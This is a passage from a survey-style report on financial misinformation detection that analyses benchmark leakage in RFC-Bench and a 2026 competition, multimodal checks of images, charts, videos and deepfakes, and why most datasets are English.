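A changed cause is usually undetectable too, because the rules require the new cause to be plausible. For example, tariffs and raw material costs can both reduce profits. The exceptions are causes that make no economic sense. In another of the removed and difficult cases, the reason for expecting the US Federal Reserve to cut interest rates is changed from economic data to investors buying shares. Investors may buy shares because they expect a cut, but their buying is not normally a reason for the Federal Reserve to make one.

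A stronger tone is visible in the text, but it is doubtful that "false" is the right label for it. One altered paragraph states that McDonald's sales growth of 3.8% was "handily outpacing" the expected 2.4%. A model labelled it true, which was counted as an error. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* describes the figures as fabricated, but the wording seems to come from the tone prompt, which forbids any change to the figures. If so, every fact in the paragraph matched the original article, and the model had a good reason to accept it. Exaggeration can mislead investors, but real financial journalists also exaggerate.

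The researchers also gave 80 examples, 20 for each alteration, to a financial professional and a student of financial engineering.

| Alteration | Professional | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | 90% | 20% |
| Changed numbers | 50% | 50% |
| Stronger tone | 80% | 80% |
| Changed cause | 65% | 80% |
| All, as reported | 71.5% | 57.5% |

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* treats the professional's score as evidence that the task is "clearly solvable" and that the models fail because of their own limitations. For changed numbers, the table suggests the opposite, because both people scored exactly what guessing would give. The professional's 90% on reversed direction may reflect memory rather than the text, since someone who works in finance could easily remember whether NVIDIA had a good year. It is also unclear how many of the 80 paragraphs were real. If all of them were altered,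 a person who always answered "false" would have scored 100%.

### The 2026 competition

In spring 2026 MisD held a competition in which teams labelled RFC-Bench paragraphs as true or false. The organisers scored entries on a public and a private test set.

| Entry | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| Fact4ac | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| Alsper | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| Coherence | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| DeepTruth | 74.7% | 75.5% |
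| mfPE | 60.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with two examples (baseline) | 55.2% | 57.0% |

Fact4ac, a two-person team from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models produced only a label. During development, the team randomly assigned 70% of the organisers' labelled paragraphs to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing.

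Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 49% and 56%. Afterwards, with no examples in the prompt, all of them scored between 94% and 96%. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 96%, the same as the largest. Adding two examples to the prompt during tuning raised the largest model's score to 97% but lowered the smallest model's to 86%.

These models can't have memorized the news, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before any of the articles appeared. *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* attributes the improvement to "subtle linguistic cues of manipulation", such as flawed causal reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Hilton paragraph contains no reasoning. If the test paragraphs had the same mix of alterations as the whole dataset, a model with 96% accuracy must have classified at least 90% of the paragraphs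 from the number-change pairs correctly. In many of these paragraphs, nothing in the text shows a reader whether the number was changed.

The models must therefore have had some other source of information. The two most likely sources are the other versions of the test paragraphs and traces left by GPT-4.1. Both are inferences from the published figures, because nobody seems to have tested either.

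### The other version in the training data

Leakage through paired items can occur when one version of a paragraph is in the training data and the other is in the test set. For example, a model trained on "Up 11.2%" with the label "true" could in principle infer that "Up 0.6%" in the test is false, even though that version never appeared in training.

Let t be the share of test paragraphs whose twins are in the training data. A model that uses every available twin perfectly and guesses the rest will have an expected accuracy of

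t + (1 − t) / 2

If a random 70% of the paragraphs are in training, t is 0.70 and the accuracy is 0.70 + 0.15 = 85%. A model that used twins perfectly would therefore score 11 points below the 96% that Fact4ac's models reached in development.

Even 85% is generous, because it requires that the team's data contained both versions of every paragraph and that the model can use one version to label the other correctly. A model trained to label one paragraph true could easily give the same label to a near copy. To avoid this, it has to retain the original figure and detect that the figure has changed.

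The limit could be higher because the 1,826 pairs came from only 1,404 articles. Some articles probably supplied several pairs, so a test paragraph could have more than one related paragraph in the training data. If any one of these were enough to reveal the answer, the highest possible score would be about 91%, still below 96%.

Fact4ac's errors suggest that seeing the other version of a story in training helped its models. The team found that the models' mistakes in development were on stories with no real version in the training data. After the final tuning, the missed falsehoods were concentrated among stories with neither version in training. The team denies that this shows a reliance on memorised data and attributes the errors to number changes that leave no clue in the text. But that doesn't explain why the models got similar changes right when they had seen the other version.

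Twins cannot explain all of the model's accuracy, however. With a random split, about 30% of the test paragraphs in development would have had no twin in training. The model made errors on 4% of all test paragraphs. Even if all of those errors fell within that 30%, the model would still have been right on about 26 of every 30 paragraphs without a twin, or 87%.

#### How the organisers divided the data

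Fact4ac made the 70:15:15 split itself, but the organisers chose the official test sets, and their rule for assigning paragraphs is not in the published accounts of the competition. Liu and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, reuse RFC-Bench in a multilingual benchmark and list 1,805 paragraphs for training and 1,652 for testing. The accuracies on the competition's public leaderboard fit a test set of 652 paragraphs, and those on the private leaderboard fit one of 1,000. These add up to 1,652, so the competition probably used the same division into training and test paragraphs.

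If the organisers assigned single paragraphs at random, about 52% of the test paragraphs had a twin in the training data. A system that used every twin correctly and guessed on the rest would score 76%. This is close to DeepTruth's score, though that may be a coincidence, and about 20 points below the scores of the top three teams.

The training and test sets are nearly equal in size, so it is also possible that the organisers split most pairs, putting one version in each set. Almost every test paragraph would then have its other version in the training set, which alone could explain the official scores. But the training set would then contain few complete pairs, so the 96% that Fact4ac measured in development would need a different explanation.

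The organisers asked teams to upload their models to check whether anyone had trained on the test set. A check for test paragraphs in a team's training data would miss this problem, because the twins would be in the official training set.

### Traces of the rewriting model

GPT-4.1 wrote every altered paragraph and none of the real ones. A model could therefore score well by recognising GPT-4.1's style, without judging whether the paragraph is true.

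The altered NIO paragraph shows what such a style might look like, with "sharply improved", "surging", "robust momentum", "highly anticipated" and "encouraging" all in three sentences. The real paragraphs are a headline followed by a summary, while the prompt for reversed direction asks for a coherent full paragraph, so the join between headline and summary may also look different. Each clue is unreliable alone, but fine-tuning can teach a model to combine many of them.

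Changed numbers could also help a model recognize false paragraphs. Under the reviewers' rules, a typical percentage increase had to be changed to less than half or at least one and a half times its original size, so altered figures should be very small or very large more often than real ones. Language models also tend to choose some numbers more often than others. Neither clue would reliably identify the false Hilton paragraph, but over hundreds of paragraphs they could raise a model's score above 50%.

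The results for untuned models support the same conclusion. On about 3,650 single paragraphs, half of them real, GPT-5.2 scored 45.7% and GPT-5 Mini 45.2%, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Guessing would almost never give scores this far below 50%. The models labelled altered paragraphs "true" more often than real ones, so the two groups must differ in some way that the models could detect. Perhaps GPT-4.1's smooth prose made them more likely to label a paragraph "true".

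Eight labelled examples then raised GPT-5 Mini's score to 57.7%. They can show the model which style goes with which label, but they contain no information about what happened to hundreds of other companies.

The similar scores of small and large tuned models also suggest that the models rely on a simple clue in the text. Larger models usually do better on tasks that require financial reasoning, as they did on FinDVer, but here a model with half a billion parameters did as well as one 64 times its size. The small RoBERTa model's near-perfect score on FinGuard fits this pattern.

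The RFC-Bench researchers checked for surface clues only in the paired task. They trained a simple classifier on the differences between the two versions in length, punctuation and numbers, and on how many words they shared. It did much worse than the typical language model at naming the alteration. This result doesn't show whether single paragraphs contain such clues, because all of these features require a second version for comparison. The classifier also didn't use word choice, where GPT-4.1's style would be easiest to recognise.

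Style and twins together fit the scores better than either does alone. If style reveals every altered paragraph except those with changed numbers, and the model needs twins for those, the expected accuracy with 70% of the paragraphs in training is 0.615 + 0.385 × 0.85, or about 94%. It is about 91% with the organisers' division and random assignment. The remaining few points could come from unusual numbers or from articles that supplied several pairs. The assumption about style is a guess, so the close match does not prove the explanation.

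A detector that relies on GPT-4.1's style would flag an honest article that a journalist had polished with a chatbot, and it would probably miss the false soda ash report that an investor made by changing a few words in a genuine one. It might have caught Sun's articles, but only because he used an AI tool to write them.

Later tests on RFC-Bench are open to one more form of leakage. *RFC-Bench-Dataset* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the altered paragraphs and links to the original articles, but not the original text, so every paragraph in it is false. A model trained on the dataset could recognise an altered paragraph without judging it, and a system with web access could follow the link and compare the two versions. There is no sign that any team in the competition did this.

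### A test that would decide

A researcher could first divide the data by article, so that all versions of a story are in the same set, either training or test, and then fine-tune the half-billion-parameter model again, which takes little computing power. If its accuracy fell from 96% to near 50%, the model had been relying on other versions of the test stories in its training data. Based on Fact4ac's errors, a fall to roughly 87% to 90% seems more likely.

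The next step is to remove the difference in style between true and false paragraphs. GPT-4.1 would rewrite each real paragraph without changing its meaning, and the new versions would replace the originals as the true examples. Both kinds of paragraph would then be written by GPT-4.1, so the accuracy of a model that had relied on style should fall sharply.

An easier test, which needs no new text, is to train the model only on original paragraphs and copies with changed causes, then test it on other articles in which rises have been changed to falls or falls to rises. Knowing that one paragraph gives the wrong reason for a fall in profits doesn't help anyone decide whether another company's shares rose, so a high score would mean that the model had learned to recognise the rewriting.

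Changed numbers need a separate control because a detector could learn to recognize the figures GPT-4.1 tends to choose, even if the surrounding prose matched perfectly. The researcher could instead take each false figure from a real article of the same kind, for example by giving Hilton the percentage that a similar article reported for another company. The false figures would then be as varied as the real ones. If the text contained no other clue, a detector should score about 50% on these paragraphs, and a much higher score would show that the data still contained a shortcut.

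## Images, charts and video as part of the claim

Many financial falsehoods reach people as pictures or videos, so a detector that processes only text can miss part of the claim. Some newer systems also process images, but there is little evidence so far that this improves their verdicts on financial claims. Most of the new datasets of charts and videos don't record whether a claim is true.

### Three kinds of visual falsehood

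The first kind is a fabricated image. On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of a large plume of smoke near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3% just after 10 a.m. and rebounded once people learned of the hoax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers. He also looked for other photos or witnesses and found none.

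News reports differ on the size of the fall. The New Arab reports that the S&P 500 fell 0.29% from Friday's close, while The Express Tribune's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) puts the fall at 0.15% and says the Dow Jones lost about 80 points. Araya and Liao write that the Dow fell 80 basis points (0.8%), but the index stood at about 33,400, so 80 points was only 0.24%. Someone probably confused points with basis points. Snopes is more careful about the cause, saying only that the picture may have led to the dip.

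In the second kind, the picture is real but the statement about it is false. Suppose someone posts a genuine photo of a queue outside a bank, taken when the branch was giving away concert tickets, and writes "Customers are rushing to withdraw their savings". A program that looks for edited images would correctly find no edits, yet the post could frighten depositors. To refute it, a checker has to find out when and why people were queuing. General news datasets cover this case. For example, OmniFake, described in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (2025), has a category for authentic images with misleading headlines.

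The third kind is a chart or table that misrepresents its data. Suppose a company's sales rose from $100 million to $104 million, and its bar chart has an axis that starts at $98 million. The second bar is then (104 − 98) / (100 − 98) = 3 times as tall as the first, so sales appear to have tripled even though every printed number is correct. If the axis started at zero, the second bar would be only 1.04 times as tall. A chart can also plot invented figures accurately, which can be detected only by checking them against the company's accounts.

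An axis that doesn't start at zero isn't always misleading. Line charts of share prices usually use one, because daily movements would otherwise be too small to see. A program that flagged every such axis would raise many false alarms on financial pages.

### Turning the picture into text, or reading it directly

One design converts the image v into a text description d(v), which can be a caption, the words printed in the image or, for a chart, a table of its values. A language model then judges the claim c by estimating P(l | c, d(v)), the probability of each label l given the claim and the description.

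Converting an image to text loses whatever the text leaves out. "Smoke rises beside a large government building" fits both a real photo and a fake one, so a model that receives only this description has to give both the same verdict. Similarly, if a bar chart is converted to a table with the values 100 and 104, the table doesn't show that one bar was drawn three times as tall as the other.

Converting a misleading chart to a table of its values hides the visual distortion from a model but also protects the model from it. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) found in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* that models answered questions about misleading charts no better than chance, on average. Two of the six remedies they compared worked, with gains of up to 19.6 percentage points: answering from a table of the chart's values, and redrawing the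 chart.

The other design gives both the text and the image to a multimodal model, which estimates P(l | c, v). The model typically divides the image into small squares, converts each into a vector and processes these vectors along with the words. It could in principle detect the strange fence in the Pentagon image. But it can lose small print if it shrinks the image first, and distorted bars in a chart can cause it to misread the data. It also produces no written description of the image for a reader to check, so it is harder to tell whether the image affected the verdict.

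Neither design can reliably date the photo of the bank queue, since that usually requires a search for earlier copies.

### Did images help on Fin-Fact?

The best test of using images to check financial claims comes from GGbond, the team that finished second in the 2025 challenge. *FMD-Mllama at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's system, which is built on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Meta's multimodal model from 2024. The model first chose the most relevant picture for each claim, then described the picture, its context and any details related to the claim.

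Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the claims, the accompanying text and these descriptions, using LoRA with a rank of 8 and five passes through the data. The model learned to output a length category for the explanation (short, medium or long), then the verdict, then the explanation. The length category probably helps with ROUGE, which gives higher scores to explanations about as long as the reference. The prompt on Hugging Face's *FMDMllama* page has a text field for "image information", so the released system seems to take descriptions rather than pictures as input.

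FMD-Mllama's second place doesn't show whether the images helped, so the team set aside part of the training data and compared three versions.

| Input | Micro-F1 | ROUGE-1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 83.5% | 0.693 | 0.764 |
| Text and image | 82.1% | 0.703 | 0.762 |
| Text and image description | 83.2% | 0.717 | 0.774 |

Images did not improve the verdicts. The paper doesn't give the number of test claims, but the unrounded scores fit a set of 358, with 299 correct verdicts from text alone, 298 with descriptions and 294 with images. These differences are too small to show that images made the verdicts worse. The descriptions brought the explanations slightly closer to the references, which is why they had a higher overall score. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions did not make the verdicts more accurate, but still conclude that their multimodal approach "significantly"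 improves performance.

The result is only weak evidence about images in general, because the text fields in Fin-Fact can reveal the verdict, leaving little for the image to add. Some images also reveal the verdict, so even an improvement would have been hard to interpret. A better test would use only claims that depend on an image, and would give the model the original image without any of the fact-checker's text.

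Most other systems trained on Fin-Fact ignored its image links. FMDLlama and Drocks used only text. Liu and colleagues' overview of the challenge lists the image link as a data field, but their standard prompt includes only the claim and its context. The overview mentions images in the methods of only one team, GGbond. Dunamu ML, GMU-MU, 1-800-SHARED-TASKS and Team FMD LLM tuned models that cannot read images, yet Dunamu ML and 1-800-SHARED-TASKS gave more correct verdicts than GGbond. FinVet, which searches Fin-Fact instead of training on it, also uses only text.

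### Tests on misleading charts

The largest test on financial charts takes them from the documents that companies file before first selling shares to the public. In *IPO-Mine*, Galarnyk, Nandi and colleagues (2026) had three people rate each of 1,185 charts from 1 (highly accurate) to 5 (highly misleading). Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (both from 2025), then rated the same charts, either directly or after reasoning about the axes, scale, legend and perspective. The table gives average ratings.

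| Charts | People | Models, direct | Models, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.48 | 2.61 | 2.51 |
| Axis not starting at zero | 2.89 | 2.85 | 3.44 |
| Two vertical axes | 2.47 | 3.00 | 2.49 |
| 3D bar charts | 3.47 | 3.13 | 3.56 |
| 3D pie charts | 3.24 | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Reasoning brought the models' overall average closer to the human one, but it made them rate charts whose axis doesn't start at zero much more harshly than people did. The prompt included an instruction to look at the axes, so the models may have given these charts worse ratings even where people found the axis harmless. Similar averages also don't show that models and people agree on individual charts. If people rate two charts 1 and 5 and a model rates them 5 and 1, the averages are identical.

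These ratings measure how misleading a chart looks, not whether its figures are true, so a neat chart of invented sales would get a good rating.

*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) presents Misviz, a general collection of 2,604 real charts. About 70% of them have at least one of 12 faults, such as bars that don't match their labels. Multimodal models did better on these charts than rule-based checkers and specially trained classifiers, though the task remained difficult. The checkers and classifiers did better than the multimodal models on artificial charts like those in the classifiers' training data.

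Misviz leaves out charts that mislead only when paired with a particular claim, which are common in financial promotion. For instance, an accurate chart of a share's best month misleads if the caption says the share always rises. Many of the sound charts in Misviz come from a Reddit forum for attractive graphics, and many of the misleading ones come from forums that mock bad graphics. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on Misviz should therefore check that the model hasn't just learned to recognise polished design.

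Two other general tests measure whether misleading charts cause models to give wrong answers. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) has over 3,000 multiple-choice examples with 21 kinds of misleading feature. *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 1,600 paired faithful and misleading charts, so it can separate errors caused by the distortion from ordinary chart-reading errors. A model can do well on these questions without warning that a chart is misleading.

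### Videos by financial promoters

*VideoConviction* (Galarnyk, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2025) collected 288 YouTube videos from 22 channels that recommend American shares. Five annotators spent 457 hours labelling 687 segments with the share, the recommended action (buy, sell or hold) and how firmly the speaker recommended it, on a scale from 1 to 3. The table shows F1 scores on these segments for three models from 2024.

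| Model and input | Share | Share and action | Share, action and firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, transcript | 72.1 | 44.8 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, transcript and video | 86.2 | 54.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o, transcript | 76.8 | 45.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o, transcript and video | 83.5 | 51.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, transcript | 77.6 | 51.4 | 28.2 |

Video clearly helped the models identify the share, probably because its ticker symbol often appears on a chart, but it seems to have done little to help them understand the advice. Without video, Gemini's score for identifying both the share and the action is about 62% of its score for the share alone; with video, it is 63%. Nearly all the improvement in the second column therefore comes from naming the right share.

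VideoConviction tests whether a model can identify what a speaker recommends and how firmly, but not whether the speaker's claims about the company are true. Galarnyk and colleagues also calculated that buying the recommended shares and holding each for six months would have earned 9.7% a year, compared with 11.3% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Such returns can't replace truth labels, because a recommendation can make or lose money whether or not it was honest.

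Several related datasets have no truth labels either. *FinCap* (2025) uses 624 of the VideoConviction clips to test captions, and *Unlocking Financial Insights* (2025) uses 470 financial advice videos to test summaries. *MM-FinEval* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the transcripts, slides and audio of 2,045 earnings calls, but uses them for forecasting.

#### Scam videos

Tests on scams come closer to misinformation. Kulsum, Sabir and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Metadata*, combined three collections of YouTube videos about giveaways, quick money and cryptocurrency. A text model that read titles and descriptions reached an F1 score of 76.6%, a model that processed video frames reached 79.6%, and a combined model reached 83.0%. The researchers also closely examined a sample of 120 scam videos. All had visual clues, but 17 had no clues in the title or description.

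The labels record whether a video is a scam, and the researchers' criteria follow YouTube's policy. Many of these videos make false promises, such as unlimited gift cards, but the policy also covers links to harmful websites. Only 146 of the 668 scams in one of the original collections were still available to download, compared with almost two-thirds of its other videos. YouTube may have removed the most obvious scams, so those that remain may be unusual. The cryptocurrency labels came from another detector, trained on titles and descriptions, and may contain its mistakes.

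*Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (Yu, 2026) studied 2,419 short finance videos from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kuaishou. The task is to find the moments when a video urges viewers to do something, such as follow the account, join a private chat group or install an app. For about half of these moments in the test set, the on-screen text contained no keyword that signalled the request. A moderation system that reads only on-screen text can easily miss them, although some of the missing words may have been spoken aloud.

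Yu added a multimodal model to such a system, and the average overlap between the predicted and actual intervals for each moment rose from 14.5% to 26.5%. Overlap here is the time the two intervals share divided by the total time that either covers. Average recall across the four kinds of prompt was 67%. But about 62% of the test events were simple requests to like, share or follow, which are not false. Invitations to private groups and similar contacts, which Yu considers the most closely linked to fraud, made up only 35 of the 984 events.

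### Deepfake investment advertisements

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has generated or altered, often to imitate a real person. Fraudsters use deepfakes to make a trusted person appear to recommend an investment. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) cites a case in which deepfake advertisements cost 5,000 Swedish investors 500 million kronor. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites a report that the Bank of Italy has warned of scam videos imitating its governor, Fabio Panetta.

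There seems to be no public test set of deepfake investment advertisements, so the best evidence comes from general deepfake collections. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that social media users and users of a detection service encountered in 2024. Its main measure is AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of freely available detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, as *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes. These results cover 2024 fakes and the detectors of that time, and both have since changed.

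Low base rates are also a problem for deepfake detection. If 1 in 1,000 advertisements is a deepfake, a detector that catches 90% of them needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. *TalkingHeadBench* (2025) suggests that detectors can't yet do this. On its 2,994 fake and 2,312 real videos of people speaking, leading detectors caught a much smaller share of the fakes when their false-alarm rate was held to that level.

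Even a perfect deepfake detector would only establish how a video was made. It would pass a real video of a promoter lying about guaranteed returns, and it would flag an accurate company announcement dubbed into another language with AI.

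## Which languages have data, and why most of it is English

Most datasets for detecting financial misinformation are in English, but several other languages have some data. In their 2023 survey, Rangapur and colleagues label 11 of 13 financial datasets as English, one as Chinese and one as Bengali. One of the 11 labeled as English is probably in Chinese, because its 8,000 items come from East Money, Sina and similar Chinese sites.

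For MFMD-Scen, Liu and colleagues translated English claims into Chinese, Greek and Bengali. They also looked for data that originated in other languages, but the few datasets they found that were specifically about financial misinformation were all in English. They therefore took the financial parts of three general collections:

- Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *MDFEND*, present Weibo21, a collection of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. MDFEND is the name of their detection model, but later papers often use it for the data too.
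- Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CHEF*, pair Chinese claims with evidence from the web.
- Kamruzzaman, Shovon and Kim (2023), in *BanMANI*, compare Bengali social media posts with the news articles behind them.

Other datasets are not specifically about financial misinformation. *MCFEND* (2024) gathers Chinese news from many sources because earlier Chinese collections relied heavily on Weibo. *Arabic Fake News Dataset (AFND)* (Khalil, Jarrah and Aldwairi, 2022) labels Arabic articles by the credibility of the website, and *AraFinNews* (El-Haj and Rayson, 2025) collects Arabic financial news to train summarisation programs. *X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) covers 25 languages other than English. The CheckThat! Lab, a yearly set of fact-checking competitions, has a task on claims with numbers, described in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026).

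| Dataset | Language | Size | Subject | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFMD-Scen | English, Chinese, Greek, Bengali | 144 claims in each | Financial | English from Snopes, the rest translated |
| Weibo21 | Chinese | 9,128 posts, 1,321 on finance | General | Native |
| CHEF | Chinese | 10,000 claims | General | Native |
| MCFEND | Chinese | 23,789 news items | General | Native |
| BanMANI | Bengali | 800 posts and comments | General | 650 by ChatGPT, 150 native |
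| AFND | Arabic | 606,912 articles | General | Native |
| AraFinNews | Arabic | 212,500 articles with headlines | Financial, no truth labels | Native |
| X-FACT | 25, including Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Spanish | 31,189 claims | General | Native |
| CheckThat! numerical claims | English, Arabic, Spanish | 8,000, 3,260 and 2,808 claims | General | Fact-checking sites |

### How much of the Chinese and Bengali data is about finance

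Weibo21 has the clearest finance category. Ten annotators independently sorted every post into one of nine subjects and discussed any post on which they did not largely agree. They put 14% of the posts under finance. An older Weibo collection has only 280 finance posts, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Model for Fake News Detection* (2026).

In their survey, Rangapur and colleagues describe all 1,321 finance posts in Weibo21 as "financial fake news", but Nan and colleagues label only 362 of them fake and the other 959 real. Rangapur and colleagues describe 1,226 Bengali items from BanFakeNews the same way, so some of those may also be genuine.

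Weibo21 takes its fake posts from those that Weibo's own moderators judged to be misinformation, and its real posts from those that a separate platform, NewsVerify, had verified. A model could therefore score well by learning what kind of post each source handles.

CHEF's financial claims are harder to identify. Hu and colleagues list five subjects (politics, public health, science, society and culture), but not finance. Yet Liu and colleagues write that they used CHEF's subject labels to select financial claims, and in the *MFMDQwen* paper they count 1,188 of them. The public files may have more labels than Hu and colleagues describe. Some claims about money could also be filed under other subjects. One example in the CHEF paper is the claim that African swine fever caused a dramatic rise in pork prices, which was true in 2020 but not in 2021.

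Liu and colleagues list their CHEF test sample for MFMD-Scen as 250 supported claims, 250 with "not enough information" and no refuted ones, although about half of all CHEF claims are refuted. If the list is correct, this sample cannot measure how well a model detects false claims. But the "not enough information" label may be a mistake for "refuted".

BanMANI fits the subject least well. In its main example, a news article reports that the Asian Development Bank approved another $110 million loan for urban health services in Bangladesh, and the manipulated post names the World Bank instead. The post is about money, but confusing the two lenders seems unlikely to lead a reader to a costly decision.

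Liu and colleagues use 101 items from BanMANI as their Bengali financial data, 52 of them manipulated. Only 5 of the 60 manipulated items in BanMANI's test set are about finance. If the 101 items are the finance items from the whole dataset, at least 47 of the 52 manipulated ones come from the training set, where ChatGPT wrote every post from a real Bengali article. These posts are not translations, but nobody circulated them, so they are not native claims either.

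### How Liu and colleagues made the MFMD-Scen claims

Liu and colleagues had two annotators label each of their 502 financial claims from Snopes as "regional" or "global", meaning potentially relevant worldwide. Under their guidelines, capital gains tax is regional, while the Dow Jones index and Michael Kors handbags are global. Annotators who didn't recognise an asset or organisation could ask ChatGPT how widely known it was. The two annotators agreed on 98.4% of the claims, and a third person settled the rest. The team kept the 144 global claims and dropped the other 358, or 71%, as too local.

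GPT-4.1 then translated the 144 claims. Two native speakers of each language rated every translation as good or poor. One person rewrote the poor ones and another checked the new versions.

| Language | Translations redone | Agreement between reviewers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 (3%) | 100% | 1.00 |
| Greek | 12 (8%) | 97.3% | 0.72 |
| Bengali | 31 (22%) | 99.5% | 0.98 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, then

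κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

The Greek kappa is low because nearly all the translations were good. Two reviewers who each approved 95% of the items at random would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). With chance agreement that high, an observed agreement of 97.3% gives a kappa of about 0.72. A handful of disputed items is therefore enough to lower the kappa, and the low figure doesn't mean that the Greek text is bad.

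The Bengali figures are more worrying because more than a fifth of the machine translations needed rewriting. A dataset that used GPT-4.1's Bengali translations without review would partly measure how well models handle bad translations.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that a claim means as much to readers in another country. Liu and colleagues print one faulty Chinese translation, of the claim that Sylvester Stallone turned down a deal with Bud Light because the brand was too "woke". A translator can find a Chinese phrase for "woke", but many readers would still need the American political background explained.

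### Why most of the data is English

Fact-checkers' verdicts are a convenient source of labels, and English has far more of them than most languages. *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025) describes a CheckThat! collection for a different task, rewriting posts as short claims. Of its 26,399 items, 13,830 are in English and the rest are spread across 19 other languages, with only 252 in Tamil. X-FACT averages about 1,250 claims per language, whereas Gupta and Srikumar took 12,311 English claims from PolitiFact alone for one of their experiments.

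Fact-checks in English are also easier to process automatically. Hu and colleagues note that many fact-checks in Chinese, Hindi and Filipino do not explicitly state the claim or give a rating, so a person has to read each article and record them. Gupta and Srikumar left out some sites that had no rating scale, and removed 54 more sites where a single label covered more than 80% of the claims. The datasets therefore underrepresent the amount of fact-checking in some languages.

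American companies and news sites publish a lot of free English text that researchers can turn into test items. FinDVer uses American company reports, RFC-Bench uses Yahoo Finance articles about US-traded shares, and four of the 13 datasets in the 2023 survey draw on the American investment site Seeking Alpha. The supply of American text also affects the data that Liu and colleagues assembled for multilingual detection with MFMDQwen. Of the 7,269 items, 59% are English, 36% Chinese, 3% Bengali and 2% Greek, and nearly all the English ones come from FinDVer and RFC-Bench.

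AraFinNews contains 212,500 Arabic financial articles, so a shortage of text cannot be the whole explanation. Arabic lacks labels showing which financial articles are true. A researcher could create false versions by altering genuine articles, as RFC-Bench did, but a model might again learn to recognise the rewriting.

Labels can also require people who know both finance and the language. None of these papers reports what such annotators cost, so the evidence that cost matters is indirect. Kamruzzaman and colleagues write that their budget prevented them from collecting many human-written posts. Generating posts with ChatGPT still took a lot of labour, because student annotators had to discard about 1,650 of the 2,300 results. CHEF needed 25 native Chinese speakers, though most of its claims are not about finance. Translation reduces the need for annotators with both skills. For MFMD-Scen,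 people with some training in finance or auditing screened the English claims, and bilingual native speakers reviewed the translations, so the reviewers didn't need financial expertise.

Researchers often build new benchmarks from old ones, so an early choice of English sources carries over into later datasets. Fin-Fact includes claims from Snopes, an American site. Some of these went into MFMD-Scen and from there into the MFMDQwen data, where 144 claims became 576 items in four languages. BanMANI takes its articles from BanFakeNews but its design from ManiTweet, an English dataset. *Overview of the CLEF--2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (2021) describes an Arabic collection of earlier fact-checks with 5,921 Arabic claims and 24,408 English ones that the organisers had translated into Arabic with Google's software. Reuse saves money and makes results easier to compare,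 but translating existing claims adds languages to a dataset without adding new claims.

### What a translated test set can measure

A critic could argue that MFMD-Scen's set of Greek claims does not measure how well models detect misinformation in Greek, because it lacks local claims, institutions, idiom and evidence, though some of these premises are stronger than others.

**Local claims.** This premise is true by design, since the annotators removed regional claims before translation. Such a test misses claims like one in X-FACT, in which the Brazilian politician Henrique Meirelles said that social security took up 57% of the budget. A Brazilian fact-checker rated this "exaggerated", and a translated set of American fact-checks is unlikely to include it. Sun Zheyuan's invented earthquake at a soda ash plant is another claim of this kind. Keeping the regional Snopes claims would not have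 helped, because a claim about American capital gains tax is still about the United States after it is translated into Greek.

The institutions named in financial misinformation are mostly local, although companies such as McDonald's operate in many countries. Native data can include mistakes that local people make about these institutions. Kamruzzaman and colleagues noticed that Bengali posts sometimes confuse the World Bank with the Asian Development Bank, or Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. But BanMANI gives the model the original article, so the model can detect these mistakes by comparing the names. A native test set therefore doesn't always test local knowledge.

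Translation only partly explains why datasets lose local idiom. *Monolingual and Multilingual Misinformation Detection for Low-Resource Languages* (2024) warns that automatic translation often fails to preserve nuance, and reviewers can restore only some of it. But the English claims in MFMD-Scen had lost the original wording before translation, because they are a fact-checker's summaries of posts. Native datasets often lose the original wording too. For example, Chinese fact-checkers tend to present false claims as rhetorical questions, and CHEF's annotators rewrote these as plain statements so that a model couldn't use the form of the sentence as a clue. This was sensible, but it means that CHEF doesn't measure how well a model handles the way people write on Weibo.

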